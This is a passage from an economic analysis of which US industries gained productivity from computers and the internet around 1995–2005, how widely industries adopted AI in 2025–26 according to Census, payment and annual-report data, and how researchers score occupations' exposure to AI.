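Retail and wholesale mattered because they employed so many people. In general merchandise, McKinsey traced the gain to Walmart, which had 9% of the market in 1987 and was 40% more productive than its rivals. By the mid-1990s it had 27% of the market and was 48% more productive. Competitors then copied its very large stores, centralised purchasing and warehousing, electronic links to suppliers and wireless barcode scanners. Their productivity rose 28% between 1995 and 1999, while Walmart's rose another 20%.

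Some of these changes needed IT and others, like the large stores, did not, but very few needed the internet. McKinsey estimated that e-commerce, still tiny in 2000, contributed less than 0.01 percentage points to the economy-wide acceleration. Drug wholesalers likewise automated their warehouses with barcodes, scanners and stock-control software that mostly predated 1995.

Securities trading was the only one of the six sectors where the internet itself raised productivity materially. By the end of 1999, customers were placing about 40% of retail share trades online, up from almost none in 1995, and the same number of front-line staff could handle ten times as many trades. McKinsey thought the internet worked so well here because the product was information that firms could digitise.

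McKinsey did not find similar gains in banking, although that explanation would predict them. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, but their productivity growth slowed. They had collected large amounts of customer data and not found a use for it. Online banking gave customers convenience that the statistics did not measure, but McKinsey judged that counting it would not have reversed the slowdown. Hotels also invested heavily in central reservation systems and got a similarly poor result.

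The case studies also weaken Stiroh's argument about the boom. McKinsey attributed half of the productivity jump in securities to the soaring stock market, which increased trading, share offerings and the value of assets under management. Almost half of the jump in general merchandise retailing came from confident customers choosing more expensive goods. So the boom did favour particular industries, including the securities firms and wholesalers that had invested heavily in IT.

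Later work supported the idea that the gains spread well beyond computer makers. Fernald and Ramnath (2004), at the Chicago Fed, found that most of the acceleration in TFP lay outside IT production, with large improvements in wholesale and retail trade. The pattern held among industries whose output is relatively easy to measure. Triplett and Bosworth went further and concluded that services led the revival. In their figures, annual growth in output per worker in services rose from less than 1% before 1995 to roughly 2.6% between 1995 and 2001, overtaking the rate in goods production. "Services" here includes shops and wholesalers as well as banks and consultancies, so a revival led by services is different from one led by information-heavy industries.

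### After the dot-com crash

The boom in IT investment ended when technology shares collapsed in 2000, but productivity growth rose from 2.45% a year in 1995–2000 to 3.51% between mid-2000 and the end of 2003 (Gordon 2004, *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*). If IT investment had been driving productivity, growth should have fallen.

Using data only up to 1999, Gordon estimated that the boom temporarily added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. He lowered the estimate to 0.27 points with data up to 2003, because productivity had kept growing strongly after the boom ended. He maintained that the sceptics had been correct on the evidence available in 1999, but accepted that little of the late-1990s gain had been cyclical. His original claim that almost nothing had improved outside manufacturing depended on the larger estimate.

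The gains had also moved. Jorgenson, Ho and colleagues (2007), in *Industry Origins of the American Productivity Resurgence*, built accounts for 85 industries from 1960 to 2005 and divided them into three groups. This table gives the percentage points that each group contributed to yearly TFP growth, weighted by sales as described in the first section:

| Industry group | Share of value added, 2000–05 | 1960–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
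|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-producing (4 industries) | 2.9% | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| IT-using | 26.2% | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Other | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| All industries | 100% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.38 |

In the late 1990s, four IT-producing industries that made up about 3% of the economy produced three-fifths of its total factor productivity growth. IT-using industries slightly reduced that growth, which is close to what Gordon had claimed. After 2000, the IT-using industries' contribution rose to 0.50 percentage points, much of it from services, while the IT producers' contribution halved.

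Studies differ on which industries count as IT-using. Jorgenson and colleagues included an industry only if IT made up more than 15% of its capital in 1995. By that rule, wholesale trade (34%) is IT-using, but retail trade (10%) and banks that take deposits (12%) are not. Their IT-using group covers about a quarter of the economy, while Stiroh's lower threshold put two-thirds of the economy in that group. Some of the large contribution that Jorgenson and colleagues attribute to "other" industries after 2000 could therefore come from businesses that Stiroh would have counted as IT-using.

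The industry breakdown also depends on the starting point. TFP growth was 0.27 points higher in the late 1990s than in 1960–95, and IT producers accounted for 0.26 of those points. But when Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2005), in *Growth of U.S. Industries and Investments in Information Technology and Higher Education*, compared the same five years with 1990–95, the IT producers' contribution rose by 0.11 points and everyone else's by 0.17. The rest of the economy had done poorly in the early 1990s, so its recovery looks larger when measured from that period.

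John Fernald dated the end of the fast productivity growth to around 2004, several years before the financial crisis that people often blame for the slowdown. He found the slowdown mainly in industries that made IT or used it intensively, as would be expected if a burst of IT-related gains had run its course. This indirectly supports Stiroh, since it would be odd for the same industries to speed up and then slow down together if IT had nothing to do with either change.

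The productivity boom lasted less than a decade, a modest result for a technology that people compared with electricity. Looking back in 2023, Paul Krugman judged the internet an economic disappointment by the numbers. Official figures partly support him. Output per hour grew 2.67% a year in 1995–2000, slightly less than the 2.87% that the United States averaged over the 26 years after 1947, with no internet and few computers. But Krugman's point is about the size of the gains, and even small gains can be shared very unevenly.

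### Were the computers responsible?

Most of these studies show that productivity rose in certain industries, and some show that those industries had more computers than others. Evidence from manufacturing makes the link between computers and productivity look weaker. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors compared several hundred narrowly defined manufacturing industries over about three decades. Outside the industries that make computers, those that had invested more in IT showed little sign of consistently faster productivity growth.

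Where output per worker did rise faster in IT-intensive factories, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that it rose because employment had fallen even further than output, which had itself fallen relative to other manufacturing. If computers lower a factory's costs, it should be able to cut prices and sell more, so this pattern looks more like an industry in decline than one that a new technology has made more competitive.

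This is strong evidence about factories, partly because their output is easier to measure than a bank's. It is weaker evidence about wholesale, retail and securities trading, where most of the gains outside IT production appeared. But it does show that Stiroh's finding, that industries with more computers improve faster, is not a general rule.

Europe poses a similar problem, because its productivity growth slowed after 1995 even though, as Gordon pointed out, Europeans used the same hardware and software as Americans. A study that Stiroh cites attributes the difference partly to lower IT investment in other industrialised countries. Gordon gave more weight to regulation that dampened competition and kept new firms out. This fits McKinsey's finding that strong or growing competition was essential to spreading new methods in all six of the fast-improving US sectors. For example, Walmart's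 rivals bought their scanners because they were losing customers to it.

### The productivity J-curve

Another possibility is that the computers worked but the gains arrived late. *The Productivity J-Curve*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, sets out one version of this idea. It starts from the co-invention described in the previous section, which creates something valuable but which national accounts mostly record as an ordinary cost.

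Suppose a distributor has 100 employees who ship 100 truckloads a week. For a year, ten of them redesign its stock system instead. Shipments fall to 90 truckloads a week, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the new system isn't counted as output. The next year all 100 employees work on shipping again, and the new system helps them ship 115 truckloads a week. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, but it is only 15% higher than before the redesign. Part of that 15% is a return on the uncounted asset, which TFP calculations wrongly include as extra efficiency.

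Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms build these assets and too high while they use them. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The curve appears when a new technology sets off a burst of reorganisation, because the two errors would largely cancel out if firms reorganised at a steady pace.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that with these hidden investments included, American TFP was about 11% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and about 16% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the difference. They inferred the investments by comparing firms' stock market values with their spending on software, hardware and research. The method is reasonable, but share prices in the late 1990s were a poor guide to what firms were worth, which makes the estimates less reliable.

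Some of the industry evidence fits the hidden-investment explanation. In Stiroh's data, industries that had added IT faster in the early 1990s had higher productivity growth in 1995–99. Excluding four industries with extreme figures, each extra percentage point of yearly growth in IT per worker over 1992–95 went with 0.09 points of later productivity growth, and this rose to 0.22 points when he measured IT growth over 1987–95. The timing of the second surge, after 2000, fits too, because firms were buying less equipment by then and could use what they had built. Gordon considered hidden investments one of the two most persuasive explanations for that surge.

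His other explanation was harsh cost-cutting. After profits and share prices fell, companies laid off workers faster than output declined. Total hours worked in the United States fell by 0.33% a year in 2000–05, according to Jorgenson and colleagues, after rising 2% a year in the late 1990s. Output per hour would rise under either explanation, so the productivity figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

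The J-curve does not easily explain the late 1990s. Michael Kiley had estimated that the disruption of installing computers reduced TFP growth by half a percentage point a year in the 1980s and early 1990s. Stiroh pointed out that IT investment sped up after 1995, so the disruption should have increased and measured growth should have suffered, but growth rose. Defenders of the J-curve can reply that the gains from earlier investments had begun to outweigh the disruption from new ones. That may be true, but an explanation that allows for gains after any delay is hard to test, and the same problem arises when people use it to explain missing gains from the current AI investment boom.

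### Problems of measurement

The industry studies all measured IT capital (computers, communications equipment and, usually, software) rather than internet use. Stiroh ranked industries by the equipment they had in 1995, so his test concerns the effects of computers bought when few industries were doing any business online. The adoption survey in the previous section measured internet use but not productivity. The belief that the internet concentrated its gains in certain industries therefore rests largely on evidence about computers in general.

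Measuring output is an even bigger problem. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which is why measured productivity in computer factories soared. They make few such adjustments for legal advice or bank accounts. Gordon thought that even the official price indexes for software and telecommunications equipment fell implausibly little. Some of the concentration of measured gains in hardware therefore arises because statisticians adjust more for quality there than in many other industries.

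The choice of price index can make a large difference to measured productivity growth in hospitals. In the early 1990s, the national accounts switched to a different official index for much of medical care. From 1995 to 1999, the new hospital index rose about 2.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the old one, according to Gordon (1999). Dividing the same hospital revenue by the new index raises output growth, and so productivity growth, by more than two points a year, which is larger than almost every change in the table of ten sectors. The difference between hospitals gaining nothing from computers and gaining a little is well within the margin of error.

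Free online services barely appear in the official figures, because national accounts value most things at the price people pay for them. When a family stops buying a printed encyclopaedia and looks things up online, measured output falls. These unmeasured benefits came largely from information-heavy industries, so the figures probably understate how much those industries improved.

Official productivity statistics for retailing leave out the customer's time. Mandel (2020), in *Pre-Pandemic Retail and Warehouse Productivity and Hours Growth, and Post-Pandemic Implications*, tried to explain why measured productivity growth in American retailing slowed sharply even as more sales moved online. Mandel treated getting goods to people as joint work by paid staff and unpaid shoppers. If a shopper used to spend 40 minutes fetching an item, and a warehouse worker and a driver now spend a total of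 ten minutes delivering it, the time required falls by three-quarters. Official statistics count only the ten new paid minutes, so productivity appears to fall. E-commerce may therefore have raised productivity in a physical industry without the gain showing up in that industry's figures.

Measurement error is less helpful in explaining why the boom ended. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf concluded in 2016 that the errors had been about as serious before 2004 as after, and so could not explain the slowdown.

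### Which industries gained

The gains concentrated in the production of IT. In the late 1990s, IT producers made up about 3% of the American economy but generated most of its growth in total factor productivity. This result has held up through disputes over business cycles and price indexes, although quality adjustment makes it larger.

Among the industries that used IT, how much information an industry handled was a poor predictor of its productivity gains. Securities and telecommunications improved quickly, as expected, but so did wholesalers and general merchandise stores, which move physical goods and contributed more to the total because of their size. Banks seemed to have every advantage but did badly. Jorgenson and colleagues found that the industries that held back American TFP growth most between 1960 and 2005 included construction and hospitals, but also insurance and business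 services.

Labour productivity gains were broader than TFP gains, as in the estimates cited in the first section. Labour productivity growth sped up in nearly two-thirds of the industries in Stiroh's data. Construction was not clearly among them, so the popular account still holds for that industry, though builders' output is hard to measure.

The internet itself probably contributed little to productivity before 2005, except in share trading. The large gains in shops and warehouses came from older technology and better management, which spread because competitors had to match them.

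## Which industries use AI now?

About a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, were using AI in autumn 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Restaurants, hotels, builders and transport firms use it least. Industries rank in nearly the same order as they did in 2000 for internet use that changed their business, except that health care has moved from below the average to slightly above it.

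### The Census Bureau's question

Most American figures on AI use by industry come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers and splits it into six groups of about 200,000. It contacts one group every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample leaves out farms, railways and public administration, and companies that operate in more than one sector count towards the national rate but not towards any sector's rate. The industry figures therefore omit many diversified companies.

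Answering is voluntary, and only about 10% of businesses did so in the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for the possibility that businesses interested in AI are more willing to fill in an online form.

Until autumn 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In autumn 2023 the rate was 3.8% nationally and 13.8% in the information sector, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). By September 2025 the national rate had reached 10%. In November the Bureau began asking instead about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%, as Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group noted. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements or organize its tax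 records should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The jump was much larger in some industries than in others. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that measured use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. This implies a rise from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. If few firms adopted AI in the weeks between the two questions, roughly six in ten manufacturers that used AI were using it only outside production, compared with about a third of the professional services firms that used it.

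The new wording also makes industries look more alike. Professional firms were 4.8 times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI on the old question, but only 2.7 times as likely on the new one. Joining the two series would make it look as if the gap had nearly halved in a few months.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that businesses in the sample were last asked the question twelve weeks earlier, under the old name. The national rate of AI use has barely moved so far. It was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census series that the consultancy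 Kent Applied keeps up to date.

### From software to restaurants

Allen's note gives rates of AI use in several industries at the end of 2025, from the Census survey of firms and the Real-Time Population Survey of workers. The manufacturing figures in this table are calculated from the changes Allen reports.

| Industry | Firms using AI in any function, end of 2025 | Workers using generative AI in their job, November 2025 |
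|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance (with insurance) | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |
| All | 18% | 41% |

Information firms were 4.6 times as likely to use AI as hotels and restaurants, and information workers were 3.3 times as likely to use it as hotel and restaurant workers. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that construction and transport were also near the bottom in the Census survey, while education was among the leaders, with information, professional services and finance.

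By spring 2026, the rate of AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retailing, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In health care and social assistance, it was 27.6% in the survey covering late September and early October, three points above the national rate at the time. Within that sector, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

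Payment records give a similar ranking at the top and bottom. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, keeps an index of how many of its business customers pay for AI products. By September 2026, more than half did. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that information firms have led the index since 2023, with finance close behind, and that construction and accommodation come last.

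In the middle of the rankings, though, health care falls below manufacturing and retailing in Ramp's data but above them in the Census figures. This may be because Ramp's method misses free tools and AI features inside other software. A clinic whose records system drafts notes for its doctors, for example, may use AI heavily without paying an AI company directly. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses.

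### Counting firms and counting workers

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary so widely partly because some count each firm equally and others weight firms by number of employees. Suppose there are nine construction firms with 10 employees each and one bank with 910. If only the bank uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does.

According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 27% of employment, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison's averages of the six Census surveys to early October 2026 show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen.

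The Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. From these responses, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted rate was between 50% and 60%. Industry still matters more than size. In the October figures, the largest firms were about twice as likely to use AI as small ones, but the difference between information firms and restaurants was much larger.

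The 32% counts a firm in full even if only one department uses AI, so the share of workers who use it should be lower. Yet 41% of workers told the Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI in their job. Part of the difference is timing, since the Census question covers two weeks and the workers' question has no time limit. Only 35% of workers had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. The difference is also partly due to employees using chatbots that their employer has not formally adopted. Bonney and colleagues found that staff used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, including some firms that did not report using AI themselves.

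Executives report the highest rates of AI use. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 of them about seven technologies, including text generators, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms used at least one, and 54% used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

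The gap between industries is also smaller when we count workers instead of firms. In the information sector, the share of workers who use AI is about twice the share of firms that do, but in manufacturing and wholesale trade it is more than three times the share of firms. Manufacturing employment is concentrated in large plants, which count the same as small workshops in a survey of firms. Surveys of workers also classify people by their employer's industry, so an accountant at a steelworks who asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet counts as a manufacturing worker using AI.

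### Office work in every industry

Every industry has some office work, such as accounting. A building firm that uses AI to draft bids, summarise planning documents and chase late payments counts as an AI user on the new Census question, even if its crew lays bricks exactly as before.

The longer Census survey suggests that much of today's use is of this kind. Among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses. Of these firms, 57% used AI in three functions or fewer. Where employees used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

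Small businesses give similar answers. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme, 64% used AI for written marketing content and 15% for coding. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so the relative popularity of these uses is more informative than the percentages themselves.

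Industries differ in what they use AI for. The North Carolina analysis found that 34% of information-sector businesses using generative AI had staff who used it to write or debug code, as did 24% of those in professional services, but coding was a fairly rare use overall. AI can change a software company's main work, which is writing code, while a builder who uses it for marketing copy is changing only a small overhead.

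Few firms have reorganised around AI. Two-thirds of firms using AI told the Census Bureau that they used it solely to help with tasks, and about 10% said they had used it to replace any task that an employee previously did. In North Carolina, where the answers are close to the national ones, most firms using AI had made no operational changes to support it. They had done little of the co-invention that distinguished business-changing internet use from basic use.

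Among North Carolina firms with no plans to adopt AI, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable" to their business, and the second was that they did not know enough about what it could do. Cost mattered less. The survey does not distinguish between tasks where AI is irrelevant and tasks where firms have overlooked its uses. For example, a builder may be right that AI can't help with bricklaying but not realize that it could help with bidding.

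### Depth of use in large companies

Yes-or-no questions about AI use don't distinguish a bank with one chatbot from a company that runs on AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the difference using the annual reports that large listed American companies must file with the financial regulator. Companies exaggerate less in these reports than in press releases because misleading investors in the reports is illegal.

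The researchers extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI, had a language model score each company from 1 to 5, and then checked the results by hand. A company scored 1 if it showed no sign of currently using AI, 2 if it was exploring AI, and 3 if AI was part of particular products or processes but the company did not yet stress any financial effect. It scored 4 if AI was in full production with explicit financial expectations, and 5 if AI was central to its strategy and embedded across its operations.

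In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of those that scored 5.

| Industry group, 2025 | No current use (1) | Exploring or limited use (2–3) | In production (4) | Deeply integrated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Technology hardware | 5% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
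| Commercial and professional services | 7% | 57% | 21% | 14% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 63% | 26% | 6% |
| Transportation | 15% | 62% | 15% | 8% |
| Retailing | 24% | 65% | 6% | 6% |
| Insurance | 4% | 87% | 9% | 0% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Energy | 55% | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| Materials | 37% | 63% | 0% | 0% |

Banks and insurers look very different here than in the surveys. Nearly all of them used AI somewhere, but fewer than one in ten had reached production scale, compared with almost a quarter of transport companies and nearly a third of health care companies. Some groups contain few companies, so a single firm can change a percentage by several points. Still, the pattern is similar to that of banks in the 1990s, which bought computers for everyone but gained little measured productivity from them.

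The technology sector's lead is real but probably overstated. Many of its companies sell AI, and a company whose annual report describes AI as central to its products earns a high score whether or not AI has changed how its own staff work. Yu and colleagues also moved Amazon and Tesla into the technology group from retailing and cars, where the standard classification lists them. Leaving them there would have made those physical industries look more advanced.

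The researchers' average scores by industry correlated at 0.76 with the Census rates of AI use for 2023–24 and at 0.87 with Ramp's for 2025, so the scores from annual reports at least rank industries in roughly the same order. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion for businesses of all sizes: adoption is growing fast, but most firms either do not use AI or do not use it intensively.

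### Whether the gap is closing

A fair test compares industries' answers to the same question at two dates. The table below does this for four pairs, using figures from Allen and the Census Bureau. Some rates are calculated from reported growth, and the last pair uses what businesses expected for the following six months.

| Comparison | Earlier rates | Later rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: finance and manufacturing | 48% and 25% (November 2024) | 63% and 40% (November 2025) | 1.9 → 1.6 |
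| Firms, old question: finance and all firms | 7.3% and 5.7% (September 2024) | 16.6% and 9.6% (September 2025) | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| Firms, new question: information and all firms | 37% and 18% (end of 2025) | 39.7% and 19.8% (spring 2026) | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| Firms, new question: information and retail | 39.7% and 14% (spring 2026) | 42% and 17% (expected, autumn 2026) | 2.8 → 2.5 |

The rate of AI use among manufacturing workers grew by 58% in a year, the fastest growth of the five large industries that Allen compared, while the rate in finance grew by about 30%. Both industries gained almost the same number of percentage points, so the gap between them stayed at about 23 or 24 points.

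The evidence from firms is mixed. Finance moved further above the average while the survey question covered only AI used in production, a stricter test. On the newer, broader question, the information sector has stayed at about twice the national rate. Health care's lead over the national rate shrank from 2.9 percentage points in the first 12 weeks of that question to 1.8 between July and October 2026, but the industry is still above average.

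In November 2025, businesses expected the gap in AI use between industries to narrow somewhat. According to Goldschlag, manufacturers, wholesalers and educational businesses expected their rates of use to rise by 5 or 6 percentage points within six months, compared with about 3 points in finance and professional services. Such forecasts have become fairly reliable for the country as a whole. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as described by TechInformed, found that over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

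Forecasts for single industries are harder to check because the Census rates for sectors have standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues cite an AI use rate of 45% for the information sector in late March 2026, about five points above the Census Bureau's figure for the following weeks. That difference is larger than most of the changes that would show whether industries are converging.

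Ratios between industries' rates of AI use will eventually fall because no industry can go above 100%. The rate among finance workers, now 63%, could rise by a little over half, while the rate among restaurant workers could more than quadruple. Basic internet use had converged this way by 2000, but use that changed how businesses worked had not. Deep use of AI has not converged yet either. Between 2022 and 2025, it spread rapidly among the technology companies in the S&P 500 and much more slowly among the rest, so the gap was widening on that measure.

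## Which occupations can AI do, and which are changing?

A firm can adopt AI without changing most of its employees' work, so economists also study occupations. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. By most recent measures, exposure is highest for office workers such as programmers, clerks and analysts, and lowest for people who do physical work. Total employment in the most exposed American occupations has kept growing since 2022, though more slowly than in other occupations. The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the most exposed jobs, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

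Occupations that are exposed to AI won't necessarily lose jobs. If AI halves the time it takes to translate a contract, an agency may need fewer translators, or its customers may order more translations.

### Scoring tasks

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built on top of it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

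Here is the calculation for an invented insurance claims clerk with five tasks:

| Task | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Enter claims in the company's records | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inspect damaged cars | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarise policy documents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train new colleagues in person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 4 |

The clerk's exposure is 4/8, or 0.5. It would be 3/8 if tasks that need extra software got no credit, and 5/8 if they got full credit.

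Eloundou and her co-authors estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed to AI, and 19% were in occupations where at least half were. Industries that process information had high exposure, while manufacturing, farming and mining had less. An industry's exposure was only weakly related to its productivity growth over the previous decade, so AI could in principle help some industries that had been improving slowly.

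The scores are rough. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same score only about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly scored general activities without knowing which occupation each one belonged to. In the database, for example, casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", though only the merchants can do it entirely at a computer.

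Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes each occupation by how much it uses 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. In an earlier survey, members of the public had rated how closely each ability relates to ten applications of AI, including image recognition and translation. For their 2023 measure, the economists kept only the ratings for language modelling and averaged them for each occupation:

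exposure = sum of (relatedness × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance describe the ability's role in the occupation. Suppose oral expression has a relatedness of 0.9 and hand steadiness has 0.1. A job in which oral expression has three times the weight of hand steadiness scores (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 0.7, and a job with the opposite weights scores 0.3.

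Telemarketers ranked first by this measure, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. Among industries, legal services ranked first and securities trading second, followed closely by insurance. The formula does not measure whether AI could do the work. A history lecturer scores high because lecturing depends on language, even if students would not accept a chatbot in the lecturer's place.

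Some older measures rated physical jobs as highly exposed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures, including one based on patents that did so. The oldest, which Frey and Osborne published in 2017, rated physical and clerical jobs as the most exposed. On average across the six, clerical jobs were the most exposed and physical jobs the least.

### Scores for today's AI

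For the 2023 scores, Eloundou and her co-authors asked about models similar to those then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 generation. Today's agents can browse the web, use office software and carry out long series of steps on their own. But economists still rely on the 2023 scores, including in most of the employment research below.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) re-scored nearly 19,000 tasks for an agent of this kind. Seven AI models rated each task after reading recent news and research about it and breaking it into steps. They had to base their score on the step that takes most of the time, so a nurse's task would not count as exposed just because AI could write the notes.

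This table shows how many Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5, depending on how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with extra software or image recognition:

| Credit for such tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new scores more than double the number of exposed workers if tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software are left out, but reduce it by a third if those tasks count fully. Most of the new ratings include more tasks that AI could speed up directly, but all of them include far fewer that would depend on extra software. No data can determine how much weight to give tasks that depend on potential software, so an estimate of "exposed jobs" means little unless readers know how much weight it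 gives them.

The instructions matter just as much. When the same seven models rated tasks without the background reading or the breakdown into steps, the middle figure rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million.

Mouchel and colleagues also made a version that gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match how people use Anthropic's Claude. In that version, the exposure of paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86 and that of market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while that of general paediatricians falls from 0.48 to 0.05. Of 22 broad occupational groups, only legal work and business and finance are more exposed than in the 2023 scores. The method largely explains why AI looks even more concentrated in information-heavy work here than it did in 2023. In the 2023 scores, the best-paid fifth of workers had 2.8 times the exposure of the worst-paid fifth. The ratio is 4.9 in the version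 matched to Claude use, 3.9 without the matching, and only 2.9 without the background reading and breakdown into steps.

### Observed exposure

AI companies can see which tasks people actually give to their models. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used this information to build a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if its 2023 score was at least 0.5 and Claude users did it often enough for work. It counts fully if users hand it over to Claude entirely and half if they work through it with Claude. The economists then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

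Suppose the claims clerk spends 20% of the week on letters, 30% entering claims, 30% inspecting cars, 10% summarising policies and 10% training colleagues. People often write such letters with Claude but go back and forth over the wording, so letters add 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points. They hand over summaries completely, which adds the full 10. Few companies have connected Claude to their claims records, so entering claims adds nothing. Some trainers prepare exercises with Claude, but training scored 0 in 2023, so it adds nothing either. The clerk's observed exposure is 20%. Weighting the 2023 scores by time would give 45%.

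In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. Thirty percent of American workers were in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and lifeguards.

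The gap between 94% and 33% is partly unused potential. For example, the 2023 raters gave authorising drug refills the top score, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Part of the gap also comes from the formula, which gives shared work half weight. An occupation whose members did every task together with Claude would score only 50%.

As Mouchel and colleagues point out, the formula also excludes any task that scored 0 in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it. This has made little difference so far, since such tasks made up only 3% of the Claude use Anthropic had observed, but it could matter more as agents improve.

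A bigger limitation is that the measure covers only one company's users. It leaves out a lawyer who uses a specialised legal product, or a clerk whose employer pays for a competitor's chatbot. Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report included a survey of about 9,700 of them. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment, and few were drivers, builders or food workers. So zero coverage for cooks may mean that AI can't help them, or that few cooks use Claude.

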